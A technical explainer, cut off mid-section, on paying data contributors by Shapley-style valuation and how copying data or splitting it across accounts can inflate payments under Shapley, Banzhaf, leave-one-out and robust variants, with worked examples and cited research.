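# Can paying data contributors by measured value invite manipulation of training data?

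## How payment by measured value works and what counts as manipulation

Data valuation is the branch of machine learning research that estimates how much each piece of training data helps a model. The resulting scores can be used to clean data, since mislabelled examples tend to score low, and to set payments. When several hospitals, firms or private people supply the data for a model that earns money, an obvious way to divide the money is by the score of each supplier's data. A supplier paid this way, called a contributor from here on, has a reason to raise the score and may find ways to do so without improving the data. The payer trains the model, measures the value of the data and distributes the money.

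Two groups proposed the idea in 2019, both using the Shapley value, a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were working with a large American hospital on a system in which patients submit parts of their medical records to a "data market", analysts pay to train models on them, and the market has to pass the money on to the patients. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, asked how to compensate each of 1,000 patients whose histories train a heart disease classifier, and named their method Data Shapley. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes Data Shapley as increasingly a standard tool, especially in healthcare, and *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*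 (2026) starts from the same formula and applies it to whole datasets and their owners.

### Why not simply pay by volume?

Paying per record is much easier than paying by measured value. But as Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025) point out in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, contributors can then earn more by submitting large fabricated datasets, which cost almost nothing to make.

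The number of records is a poor guide to their value, even when everybody is honest. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres by how much each centre helped to predict several cancers. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that adding its patients made predictions worse on average. A per-record rule would still have paid the centre for all of them. The likely reason for the negative value was innocent. Age was the strongest single predictor of colon cancer across all the centres, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age, so the centre's records led the model to learn a pattern that failed elsewhere.

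The case for paying by value is that the payer wants a better model and pays only for data that improves it. Worthless padding should therefore earn nothing, but that depends on how the payer computes the value.

### From data to money

The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. Contributors hand over their datasets. In federated learning, where the data stay on the contributors' own machines, they take part in training from there instead.
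2. The payer trains a model on everyone's data, and then trains it again on many different subsets of the contributors.
3. The payer tests each of these models, usually on data held back from training, and records the scores.
4. From the table of scores the payer computes a value for each contributor and turns it into a payment.

Step 2 takes the most computation. Ten contributors form 1,024 subsets and thirty form more than a billion, so nobody scores every subset when there are more than a handful of contributors. In practice, payment "by Shapley value" is therefore based on an estimate. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the value by adding contributors to the training set one at a time in a random order, recording how much the score rises with each addition, and averaging over many such orders. Within each order, they stop once the score is close to that of the full data and count the remaining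 additions as zero. Jia and colleagues showed that a provably accurate estimate for N contributors needs on the order of N² log N model evaluations with plain sampling, and N(log N)² with a more efficient design.

Step 4 can also be done in different ways. The simplest conversion pays one unit of money per unit of value, but Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, assume only that a contributor's reward rises with their own value and falls with the combined value of the others. The reward could be revenue or a better version of the trained model. Under this kind of conversion, a contributor can gain by lowering other people's values, even if their own stays the same.

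### The formulas

Let $N$ be the set of contributors, $n$ their number, and $S$ any subset of them. The utility function $U$ gives each subset a number. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, write it as the composition of two parts,

$$U(S) = V(\mathcal{A}(S)),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm that turns data into a model and $V$ is the performance metric that scores the model, for instance its accuracy on a test set. It is convenient to subtract the score of a model with no training data, so that $U(\emptyset)=0$. Every value is therefore relative to an algorithm, a test and the rest of the data. Ghorbani and Zou are explicit about this: the same patient's record may be worth more to a logistic regression than to a neural network, and its value should change if the task changes from predicting whether someone gets heart disease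 to predicting at what age.

The basic quantity is the marginal contribution of contributor $i$ to a set $S$ that does not yet include $i$:

$$U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S).$$

The leave-one-out value is the marginal contribution to everyone else's data combined, $U(N)-U(N\setminus\{i\})$. It needs only one extra training run per contributor. (Influence scores approximate it from gradients and save even that run.)

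Paying contributors their leave-one-out value can leave part of the model's worth undistributed. For example, a model might be worth 10 when trained on either A's or B's data alone, and 16 when trained on both. The combined worth is less than 20 because the model learns some of the same things from both datasets. Removing either dataset lowers the worth from 16 to 10, so each contributor's leave-one-out value is 6. The payments total 12, leaving 4 of the 16 undistributed.

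Leave-one-out values can also err in the opposite direction, adding up to more than the total value. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a venture that is worth 1 if everyone takes part and nothing if anyone is missing. Each member's leave-one-out value is then 1, so a payer with three contributors would owe 3 out of revenue of 1.

Shapley's solution is to average over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. If $P_i^{\pi}$ denotes the contributors who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, then

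$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-U(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

In the example, A and B can come in two orders. In either order, the first adds 10 and the second adds 6, so each averages 8, and the two payments add up to exactly 16.

Many orders put the same people ahead of $i$, so one can group them and write the sum over sets instead:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_{|S|}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right].$$

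A semivalue is any value of this form whose weights depend only on the size of the set $S$. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to one over all the sets $i$ could join, so $\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}w_s=1$. Three choices of weights matter most for payment.

| Value | Weight $w_s$ on each set of size $s$ | Total weight on sets of size 0, 1 and 2 when $n=3$ |
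|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $1/\left(n\binom{n-1}{s}\right)$ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{\,n-1}$ | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $s=n-1$, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight. In a large group, Banzhaf therefore puts nearly all the weight on sets with about half the contributors, because there are so many more of them. With two contributors the formulas give the same result, so A and B would each get 8 under Banzhaf too. They differ in the all-or-nothing venture with three members, where Shapley gives each member 1/3 of the revenue and Banzhaf gives each 1/4, leaving 1/4 undistributed.

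Researchers have changed the weights for reasons other than payment. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, designed an adjustable family of semivalues that can give more weight to small sets, because one more data point barely changes the score of a model that already has plenty, and random noise then swamps the difference. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, showed how large the noise can be. They valued 20 images from a standard collection five times, changing only the random seed of the neural network's training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley, against 0.856 for Banzhaf. Under the first two rules, payments for single images would have been close to random. A contributor with thousands of images presumably has a steadier score, since removing them all changes the model more, but the experiment did not measure that.

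### What the axioms promise

The Shapley value owes much of its standing to a theorem. Shapley proved that it is the only value that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all contributors add up to $U(N)$.
- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same amount to every set of the others receive the same value.
- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any set receives zero.
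- Linearity: if the utility function is a sum of two others, each contributor's value is the sum of their values under the two. A patient's value for a test of 1,000 cases is thus the sum of the values for the single cases.

Dropping the efficiency condition leaves the family of values called semivalues. Ghorbani and Zou listed only the other three conditions, and mistakenly stated that these determine the Shapley formula up to a constant factor and that leave-one-out fails them. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf both meet all three, so efficiency is needed to single out Shapley.

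The importance of efficiency depends on what the scores are used for. Kwon and Zou argue that it is not essential in machine learning, and they are right about finding bad labels, because only the ranking matters there and doubling every score leaves it unchanged. When the scores set payments, efficiency is the axiom that makes those payments add up to the revenue. A payer who prefers Banzhaf scores can rescale them to match the revenue, but Burnat and Davidson treat the rescaling as a separate operation that can change whether a manipulation is profitable.

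All four axioms apply to a given game. In the standard set-up, described in *Advances in Value Theory* (1990), a game consists of a finite set of players and a worth for every coalition they could form, both fixed before anyone computes a value. Ghorbani and Zou likewise start from a fixed training set. In a data market, however, contributors determine the set of players by deciding how many accounts to open, and the worth of every coalition by deciding what data to put in each account. Burnat and Davidson base their critique on this point.

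### What honest reporting would require

Incentive compatibility is the central notion in mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with rules for self-interested people who hold private information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, traces the notion to Leonid Hurwicz in 1972. A payment rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each contributor's best choice. There are three versions, which make different assumptions about the other contributors. Let $u_i(r_i, r_{-i})$ be contributor $i$'s payment minus costs when $i$ reports $r_i$ and the others report $r_{-i}$, and let $t$ stand for honest reports.

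The dominant-strategy version is the strictest. Honesty must be best whatever the others do, whether they are honest, lying or absent:

$$u_i(t_i, r_{-i}) \ge u_i(r_i, r_{-i}) \quad\text{for all } r_i \text{ and all } r_{-i}.$$

The Nash version asks only that honesty be best when the others are honest too:

$$u_i(t_i, t_{-i}) \ge u_i(r_i, t_{-i}) \quad\text{for all } r_i.$$

In the Bayesian version a contributor does not know what the others hold and goes by probabilities. Honesty must be best on average, given what $i$ knows and given that the others report honestly:

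$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(t_i, t_{-i})\mid t_i\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(r_i, t_{-i})\mid t_i\right] \quad\text{for all } r_i.$$

The first version differs greatly from the other two in practice. A rule with only the Nash property may have a second equilibrium in which everyone lies and nobody gains by stopping. Chen and colleagues prove that no nontrivial rule achieves the strict version in their data market, because a contributor whose rivals collected nothing can invent data unchecked.

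Two further properties concern the money. Budget balance means the payments add up exactly to the value or revenue being shared out. Individual rationality means nobody loses by taking part, though definitions vary. Chen and colleagues require each contributor's payment to cover the cost of collecting the data. Burnat and Davidson require only that no account with a nonnegative contribution receive a negative payment, so a rule can meet their definition even if the payments don't cover contributors' costs.

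Having all of these at once is hard. The textbook case is a group of neighbours deciding whether to build a bridge. Under the Clarke-Groves rule, each states what the bridge is worth to them, the group builds if the total exceeds the cost, and each then pays the cost minus the sum of what the others stated. Honesty is a dominant strategy because nobody's statement affects their own price, but the payments generally don't add up to the cost of the bridge. A later rule by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balances the budget by requiring only Bayesian honesty, but some neighbours would rather not take part under it.

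### Why fairness does not bring honesty with it

The fairness axioms and the incentive properties have one requirement in common: efficiency is the same as budget balance, provided that $U(N)$ is the sum of money the payer has to share. If $U(N)$ is a percentage of correct answers, someone has to set a rate for converting it into money.

Individual rationality, as Chen and colleagues define it, does not follow, because $U$ does not include collection costs. If A spent 9 gathering data, the fair payment of 8 leaves A worse off by 1. An honest contributor can also have a negative value, as Nottingham did, and would owe the payer money if the payer applied the formula literally.

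The Shapley axioms don't guarantee incentive compatibility either, because they apply to a fixed game. Incentive compatibility compares what a contributor earns from an honest report with what they would earn from a different one, and the two reports produce different tables of scores. The axioms constrain how to divide the worth in each table. Linearity does connect different tables, but only by adding them up for the same players. Suppose A changed the submission so that A's data alone scored 12, while B's score stayed at 10 and the joint score at 16. The Shapley formula would now give A 9 and B 7, and those payments satisfy all four axioms, just as 8 and 8 did before. Similarly, symmetry requires equal pay for two accounts with interchangeable data, whether two people own them or one.

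### What a contributor can do

The possible moves are these.

- Copy: submit the same records, or near-copies of them, more than once (replication).
- Split: divide one dataset among several accounts that pose as separate contributors (a false-name split).
- Misreport: supply data other than what was really collected, such as invented figures, or use different data in different training runs while the payer is measuring.
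- Alter: edit, paraphrase or hand-pick genuine records so that they do better on the payer's test.
- Poison: supply data meant to damage the model or change its behaviour, for example by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Overstate costs: where the payment depends on declared costs, declare more than the data cost to collect.

Contributors can combine these moves, most naturally by copying a dataset and spreading the copies over several accounts. The available moves also depend on the set-up. A payer who holds all the files can at least check that a contributor's records stay the same from one training run to the next. In federated learning, the payer never sees the records, and the contributor participates anew in each run.

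The usual measure of success is the manipulation gain, which is the contributor's total payment across all their accounts after the manipulation, divided by their payment for honest reporting. If A would receive 8 for honest reporting and 10 after manipulation, the gain is 1.25. Any gain above 1 means that manipulation increases the payment. The ratio is not meaningful if the honest payment is zero or negative. It also ignores the expense and effort of the manipulation, so a gain slightly above 1 may not be worthwhile. A gain below 1 may not deter poisoning, because someone who wants the model to misbehave may accept a gain of 0.5.

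## Submitting copies of the same data

Under the Shapley value, a contributor can often earn more by submitting the same dataset twice under two names. In the earlier example, A's and B's data are worth 10 each alone and 16 together, so each contributor receives 8. Suppose A uploads the same file again from a second account. The copy adds no value, so A's two accounts together are still worth 10 without B and 16 with B, but the payer now counts three contributors. B comes first in a third of the possible orders and adds 10. In the other orders, B comes after at least one of A's accounts and adds 6. B's payment therefore falls from 8 to (10 + 6 + 6)/3 = 7.33, and A collects the remaining 8.67, a manipulation gain of 8.67/8 = 1.08.

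If A holds $m$ accounts, B comes first in one order out of $m+1$, so A's total is

$$10-\frac{4}{m+1}.$$

It approaches 10 as A adds accounts. The first copy brings in the most, 0.67, and the second adds 0.33.

The other two rules respond quite differently to the same copies.

| Accounts A holds | Shapley: A's total / B | Banzhaf: A's total / B | Leave-one-out: A's total / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 6 / 6 |
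| 2 | 8.67 / 7.33 | 8 / 7 | 0 / 6 |
| 3 | 9 / 7 | 6 / 6.5 | 0 / 6 |
| 10 | 9.64 / 6.36 | 0.16 / 6.00 | 0 / 6 |

Leave-one-out drops to zero for both of A's accounts because removing either one doesn't reduce the model's performance while the other holds the same file. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) states more generally that leave-one-out pays less than Shapley when two contributors' data are very similar (an exact copy is the extreme case), and more when their data complement each other. But honest people can have identical data too, and Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) point out in *A Marketplace for Data* that two such sellers would both get nothing, however valuable their data.

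Under Banzhaf, each of A's accounts adds value only to sets that contain none of A's other accounts, which are the empty set (where it adds 10) and B alone (where it adds 6). With two accounts, each has four sets it could join, so it earns (10 + 6)/4 = 4 and A's total stays at 8. A third account doubles the number of sets to eight, so each account earns 2 and A's total falls to 6.

### Copying pays when the data overlap

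A gains because A's and B's data partly substitute for each other, so whoever comes second adds less. Extra accounts make it more likely that one of A's comes before B. A's total payment therefore rises from the honest payment of 8 towards 10, the value of A's data alone.

If the data were complements, copying would reduce A's payment. Suppose the joint model were worth 24 instead of 16. Without copying, each contributor would receive 12, and one copy would cut A's total to 11.33. More copies would lower it further toward 10, the same limit it rises toward when the joint model is worth 16.

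Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove the general result under two assumptions. One is that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the same data. The other is diminishing returns, known as submodularity: a contributor never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Shapley pay then never falls as copies multiply, and it tends to the stand-alone worth of the copied data. Their proof writes the total pay of a contributor with $k$ extra copies as

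$$\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\alpha_c^{k}\,z(c),\qquad \alpha_c^{k}=(k+1)\binom{n-1}{c}\,w_c^{(n+k)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of contributors before the copying, $z(c)$ is the contributor's average marginal contribution to sets of $c$ others, and $w_c^{(n+k)}$ is the weight the rule puts on a set of size $c$ when there are $n+k$ accounts. Copying changes the weights but not $z(c)$. For A, $z(0)=10$ and $z(1)=6$. One copy moves the Shapley weights from (1/2, 1/2) to (2/3, 1/3), which puts more weight on the empty set, where A adds more. The Banzhaf weights stay at (1/2, 1/2) after one copy and fall to (3/8, 3/8) after two.

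Both assumptions hold roughly for real models. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) gave each of ten parties 1,000 images of one handwritten digit and let the party with the zeros submit up to 50 copies of its data. Accuracy on the full test set of 10,000 images fell only slightly. Accuracy on the zeros rose at first and then levelled off, so copies do have some effect. Han and colleagues found that marginal contributions fell steadily as the sets grew on three larger tasks.

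The gain can be much larger than A's 8%. Agarwal and colleagues show that submitting $c$ extra copies in a market of $M$ sellers multiplies a seller's Shapley pay by at most $(c+1)M/(M+c)$. The pay reaches this limit when all sellers have identical data. Among 100 such sellers, a single copy would raise a seller's pay by 98%. The incentive to copy is therefore strongest when many sellers have similar data.

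### A copy looks like an honest twin

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that, when accounts are anonymous, no payment rule can distribute all the revenue, pay equally for equal data, and keep copying from being profitable. Suppose A and B hold identical data, so each gets half the revenue. If A submits a copy, the payer sees three identical datasets and has to pay a third for each, so A gets two thirds. The payer could refuse to pay for the third dataset, but it might belong to an honest newcomer, C, who happens to hold the same data, and the payer cannot tell these cases apart.

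The proof does not rule out two remedies. A payer who knows which accounts belong to the same owner can merge them before computing anything. A payer can instead charge a fee for each account, which changes the sum to be shared.

### Penalising similarity

Agarwal and colleagues chose to give up budget balance. In their market, retail stores sell series of foot-traffic counts to logistics companies that want to forecast demand, and each seller supplies one series. The payer computes each seller's Shapley value $\hat\psi_i$ and then shrinks it according to how closely the seller's series $X_i$ resembles the others:

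$$\psi_i=\hat\psi_i\,\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{SM}(X_i,X_j)\Big).$$

SM is a similarity score between 0 and 1, for instance the cosine similarity $|\langle X_i,X_j\rangle|/(\lVert X_i\rVert\,\lVert X_j\rVert)$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. More generally, if $f(x)$ is the factor applied to a seller whose similarities to all others sum to $x$, exact copying never pays in any market if and only if

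$$(c+1)\,f(x+c)\le f(x)$$

for every number of copies $c$ and every $x\ge 0$. The exponential penalty meets this condition from $\lambda=\ln 2$ upwards, where each exact copy halves the pay of every account holding that data. Dividing by the number of look-alikes, $f(x)=1/(1+x)$, seems the natural choice but fails as soon as anyone else's data are similar.

The penalty works against exact copies, but it also reduces payments to honest sellers. In Agarwal and colleagues' example with $\lambda=1$, two honest sellers with identical data each receive $1/(2e)$ of the revenue, about 18%, instead of half. If one of them submitted a copy, that seller's total would fall to 9%. The losses grow quickly with the number of sellers who have similar data. Even at $\lambda=\ln 2$, ten honest sellers with identical data would share 1/512 of the revenue. Identical data are rare, but ten sellers with a similarity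 of 0.5 to one another would still share only 4%. Ohrimenko and colleagues also object that the penalty cuts the pay of parties who never copied anything.

A's copying also hurts B far more than it does under the plain Shapley value. Suppose that A's and B's data have a similarity of 0.5. At $\lambda=\ln 2$, both start with 5.66. If A submits a copy, A drops to 3.06 and B drops to 3.67. A contributor who profits when rivals earn less may accept its own loss to cause theirs.

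Near-copies are a further weakness, because the theorem covers only exact copies and a disguise that makes no difference to the model may lower the similarity score. For example, a linear regression with an intercept gives the same predictions whether a temperature series is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But if the temperatures average 0°C with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the cosine similarity of the two versions is only about 0.49. The penalty for the disguised copy is then 29% of A's Shapley total instead of 50%. That still deters A in the example with B, but it would not deter copying among ten sellers whose data are interchangeable for the model but unrelated according to the similarity score. One copy would raise the copier's Shapley total by 82%, leaving the copier about 29% ahead after the penalty.

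### Charging for every account

Ohrimenko and colleagues keep the budget balanced by making every contributor a customer as well. Hospitals that pool their scans, for example, all receive the joint model. Each party pays for its improvement over the model it could have trained alone, $a_i=U(N)-U(\{i\})$, and the market divides the sum of these charges among the parties. The division follows the Shapley value of a changed utility function,

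$$v(S)=U(S)+\sum_{j\in S}\big[U(S)-U(\{j\})\big],$$

which adds to the worth of the model what each member gains from it.

A and B each pay 6 and have equal shares, so each gets 6 back. If A submits a copy of its data from a second account, that account has to pay another 6 for a model A already has, which brings the total charges to 18. B's Shapley value under $v$ is (10 + 18 + 24)/3 = 17.33 out of 34, which leaves 49% for A's accounts. A therefore receives 8.82 of the 18 but pays 12, and loses 3.18 by copying.

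Their experiment used two parties to recognise the digits 0, 2 and 8. One party held images of 0 and 8, and the other held images of 2 and 8 and entered four copies of its data. With plain accuracy as the utility function, the copier's combined Shapley value rose with each copy and the honest party's fell. With the changed function, the two values stayed equal. A simple calculation gives the same result. If each party alone gets two thirds of the test right and both together get all of it right, the copier's share under $v$ is exactly half for any number of copies. The copier also pays a charge for each copy, so copying loses money.

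The general proof is weaker than the experiment suggests, because it assumes that data are complements, so that each dataset adds more the more data are already there. Under that assumption, copying is unprofitable even with the plain Shapley value, as the variant with a joint worth of 24 showed. Ohrimenko and colleagues describe the assumption as sufficient but not necessary, and the digit experiment, where both parties held eights, goes beyond it. But when the assumption doesn't hold, the charge can fail to deter copying. Suppose A's data alone are worth 16, B's alone are worth 10, and the two together are worth 16. A's charge is then zero, as is the charge for any copy, and making one copy raises A's net receipts from 3.82 to 4. The charge deters contributors who need the joint model, and a contributor with the best data may not need it.

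Contributors who come by similar data honestly fare better here than under the similarity penalty. If C honestly held the same data as A, each would pay 6 and receive 4.41, but each would also get a model improvement worth 6. Disguising a copy doesn't avoid the charge, because the charge doesn't depend on detecting similarity. The main limitation is that the parties only pay one another, so the scheme doesn't help a company that wants to pass outside revenue on to patients who have no use for the model.

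Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022), in *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, use a simpler formula for the same kind of market. Each of the $n$ parties receives the full model and the sum

$$p_i=n\phi_i-U(N),$$

where a negative sum is a payment into the pool. The sums add up to zero, and parties whose Shapley value is below the average pay those above it. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately keep balance and symmetry and give up general protection against copying. They prove that a party with a negative $p_i$ cannot gain by copying, however many copies it enters. A and B both start at zero, and a copy would cost A 6. A dominant party can still gain, though. Let A's data alone be worth the full 16, and let two other parties' data be worth 4 each alone and 8 together. A receives 20 when honest and 21.33 with one copy, at the expense of the other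 two.

In *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme of this type that uses predictions instead of a joint model. Parties share only their models' predictions on public data, and a host combines these into an ensemble. A party's contribution is its model's average weight in the ensemble. This determines how many of the combined predictions the party receives and how much money it gets from the other parties. Parties can also pay for more predictions. Hu and colleagues prove nothing about parties who enter the same model twice; the scheme's "Fair-Replication Game" sets the exchange rate between money and predictions. The effect of entering a copy would depend on how the ensemble sets its weights. If it takes a plain average, one of two parties could raise its weight from one half to two thirds with a single copy, which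 would also pull the combined predictions towards its own.

### Changing the weights

Payers with outside revenue can instead choose a different semivalue. Han and colleagues give the exact condition for one to be safe against any number of exact copies, given their two assumptions:

$$\alpha_0^{k}+\alpha_1^{k}+\dots+\alpha_p^{k}\ \le\ \alpha_0^{0}+\alpha_1^{0}+\dots+\alpha_p^{0}\qquad\text{for every } p \text{ and every } k.$$

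Copying must never increase the total weight on sets up to any given size, because a contributor adds most to small sets. Shapley fails this condition, while Banzhaf and leave-one-out meet it.

They also construct a rule that meets it, the Robust Shapley value. It keeps the Shapley weights for sets of at least $h=\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$ others and gives every smaller set the weight of a set of size $h$. With two contributors, the weights are the same as Shapley's, so A and B still get 8 each. When A enters a copy, the empty set gets a weight of 1/6 instead of Shapley's 1/3, and A's total falls to 5.33.

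Neither Banzhaf nor Robust Shapley balances the budget. After A's copy, Banzhaf pays out 15 of the 16 and cuts B's pay to 7, while Robust Shapley pays out only 11 and cuts B's pay to 5.67, although B did nothing wrong. Both methods would treat two honest contributors with the same data just like A's two accounts. Robust Shapley also underpays contributors whose data don't overlap, because its weights add up to less than one. Ten such contributors would together receive about 70% of the revenue, while Banzhaf would pay them all of it.

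If a payer scales the payments up to match the revenue, the first copy becomes profitable under Banzhaf. Scaling raises A's payment from 8 out of 15 to 8.53 out of 16. With this scaling, the first copy is profitable whenever the data overlap, because it leaves the copier's Banzhaf total unchanged and lowers everyone else's. Scaling up Robust Shapley would give A 7.76, so copying would still not pay in this example. It would pay if A's and B's data were identical, by the impossibility argument above.

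Han and colleagues tested the rules in simulated data markets, where neural networks predicted forest cover types or classified images from two standard collections, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. One player submitted more and more copies, against five honest players for forest cover, four for CIFAR-100 and three for Tiny ImageNet. Under Shapley, the copier's share of all payments rose in every setting, including one where the players held different subclasses of images. Han and colleagues report that Banzhaf and Robust Shapley were robust to the copying, and that leave-one-out reacted strongly to the randomness of training. They plot shares rather than amounts and argue that this preserves the trend, which is not quite right for Banzhaf at the first copy. In the example, A's total stays at 8, but A's share rises from 50% to 53%.

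For near-copies, they prove that small alterations bring only small gains. Suppose an altered copy adds as much value as the original to sets without any of the copier's data, and at most $\varepsilon$ to sets that already contain some. Altering all $k+1$ versions then earns the copier at most $(k+1)\varepsilon$ more than exact copying. If A's altered file improves the model by 0.3 even when the original is present, A's Banzhaf total is 8.3, the same as A would earn by submitting both files from one account. The payer doesn't need a similarity score to get this result. However, the bound offers little protection against a paraphrase or synthetic variant that improves the model substantially even when the original is present. Burnat and Davidson group such variants before computing any values.

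### Measuring volume

Volume-based valuation, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021, scores a dataset without a test set, by how widely its records spread over the space of possible inputs. Repeating a record does not widen the spread. Burnat and Davidson describe the method as robust to replication by construction, but add that it does not address paraphrases or the splitting of a dataset without copying. A paraphrase can occupy a different point in the space from the original and so count as new coverage. Without a test, the method also lacks the main safeguard of paying by measured value, since invented records would score well too if they were spread widely.

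A payment rule can reward copies even when the score it uses ignores them. In the example, the utility function ignores A's second file, but A still gains because the Shapley formula treats each account as a separate contributor. The same would happen wherever datasets overlap if a payer used volume as the utility function and divided the money among accounts by Shapley value.

### Copying someone else's data

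The definitions of robustness in Agarwal et al., Han et al. and Ohrimenko et al. all concern people who copy their own data. But a contributor may also be able to submit a copy of someone else's, for instance if B's data are text from a public website. If A submits A's own file from one account and B's from another, A's Shapley total rises from 8 to 11.67, much more than from copying A's own file. A receives 11 under Banzhaf, 9.50 under the similarity penalty at $\lambda=\ln 2$ if A's and B's data look unrelated, and 8.33 under Robust Shapley, so A profits under each of these rules.

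Leave-one-out is the only method that gives A no direct gain. A still receives 6 and the copy of B's file earns nothing, but B's own payment falls from 6 to zero. If the payer then scales up the payments to equal the revenue of 16, A receives all of it.

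## Splitting one dataset across several accounts

Contributors can raise their Shapley pay without copying anything, by dividing one dataset among several accounts. Burnat and Davidson show this with two contributors, A and B, whose data are useless separately and worth 1 together, so each earns 1/2. A then splits its records between two accounts so that the data are worthless unless both accounts take part. All three accounts are now essential, so the payer gives each 1/3, and A collects 2/3. The model is no better, but B's pay has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. Because the two contributors' data are complements, copying would instead have cut A's total to 1/3.

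More generally, suppose that $n$ contributors are all indispensable and one of them splits into $k$ indispensable accounts. The payer then faces $n+k-1$ accounts that deserve equal pay, so the splitter's share rises from $1/n$ to $k/(n+k-1)$, a manipulation gain of

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

With ten contributors, using two accounts gives a gain of 1.82 and using five gives 3.57. Data that are only useful in combination are fairly common in machine learning. Burnat and Davidson mention a contributor who owns two rare classes, or both sides of a set of translations, and can put each part in a different account.

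Other semivalues give different results. In the two-person example, the Banzhaf value pays A's $k$ accounts $k/2^k$ in total, which is still 1/2 with two accounts and falls to 3/8 with three. But if the payer scales the payments up to match the revenue, all accounts receive equal shares and A gains as much as under Shapley. Leave-one-out does worst because removing any account destroys the whole value, so with two accounts A's claim doubles from 1 to 2, although there is only 1 to distribute.

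### Splitting with ordinary diminishing returns

Indispensable data are an extreme case. With two contributors, one can work out exactly when a split pays under Shapley. Let $m(X)$ be what B's data add to a part $X$ of A's data. B's honest pay is the average of $m(\emptyset)$ and $m(A)$. Once A splits into $A_1$ and $A_2$, B comes first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and between A's two accounts in the rest. The revenue hasn't changed, so A gains whatever B loses:

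$$\frac{1}{6}\big[m(\emptyset)+m(A)-m(A_1)-m(A_2)\big].$$

A therefore gains by splitting if what B adds to one half of A's data, averaged over the two halves, is less than the average of what B adds to no data and what it adds to all of A's data. In the opening example, B adds nothing until both halves are present, so A gains 1/6. If either half alone were enough to make B's data useful, A would lose 1/6.

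Typical training data fall between these cases, but splitting them is still profitable. In the earlier example, A's and B's data are worth 10 each alone and 16 together. If only the amount of data matters and performance levels off smoothly, following $25(1-0.6^x)$ for $x$ contributors' worth of data, B's data add 10 on their own, 7.75 to half of A's data and 6 to all of it. Splitting in two then raises A's pay from 8 to 8.08. A could get 8.67 by adding one copy of its data instead, but a payer who removes duplicates would catch the copy and miss the split.

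Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, prove that such gains are the rule. They call the manipulation a shell company attack, and consider groups of records drawn at random from the same source. Let $g(s)$ be the average improvement from adding one more record to $s$ others. Splitting any group in two raises its expected Shapley pay if, for every $s$,

$$g(s)-g(s+1)>g(s+1)-g(s+2).$$

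Performance that levels off usually meets this condition, because each record adds less than the one before, but the drop from one record to the next shrinks as data accumulate. So contributors have a reason to split their data across accounts whether their data overlap with other contributors' data or complement them.

The gain can also be large when data are very redundant. If any single account could train the full model, all accounts would again receive equal pay, and splitting would bring the same gain of $nk/(n+k-1)$ as when every account is indispensable. This gain is also the limit that Agarwal and colleagues found for copying.

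A contributor needs to know something about the others to be sure of gaining from a split. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies groups that succeed once their combined weight reaches a quota, much as a model might become usable only above a certain amount of data. Suppose three players each have a weight of 2, and one splits into two accounts of weight 1. With a quota of 6, the splitter's Shapley share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With a quota of 5 it falls to 1/6, and with a quota of 4 it stays the same. The paper proves that splitting into two accounts can at most double a player's share, whereas a badly chosen split can reduce it by a factor that grows with the number of players. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that when several large players all split, their combined Shapley share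 never exceeds twice their share of the total weight.

Aziz and colleagues also show that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases. This gives a payer little protection, because the problem is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, and under the condition of Lee and colleagues any split is profitable on average.

### Why no Shapley payment is proof against every split

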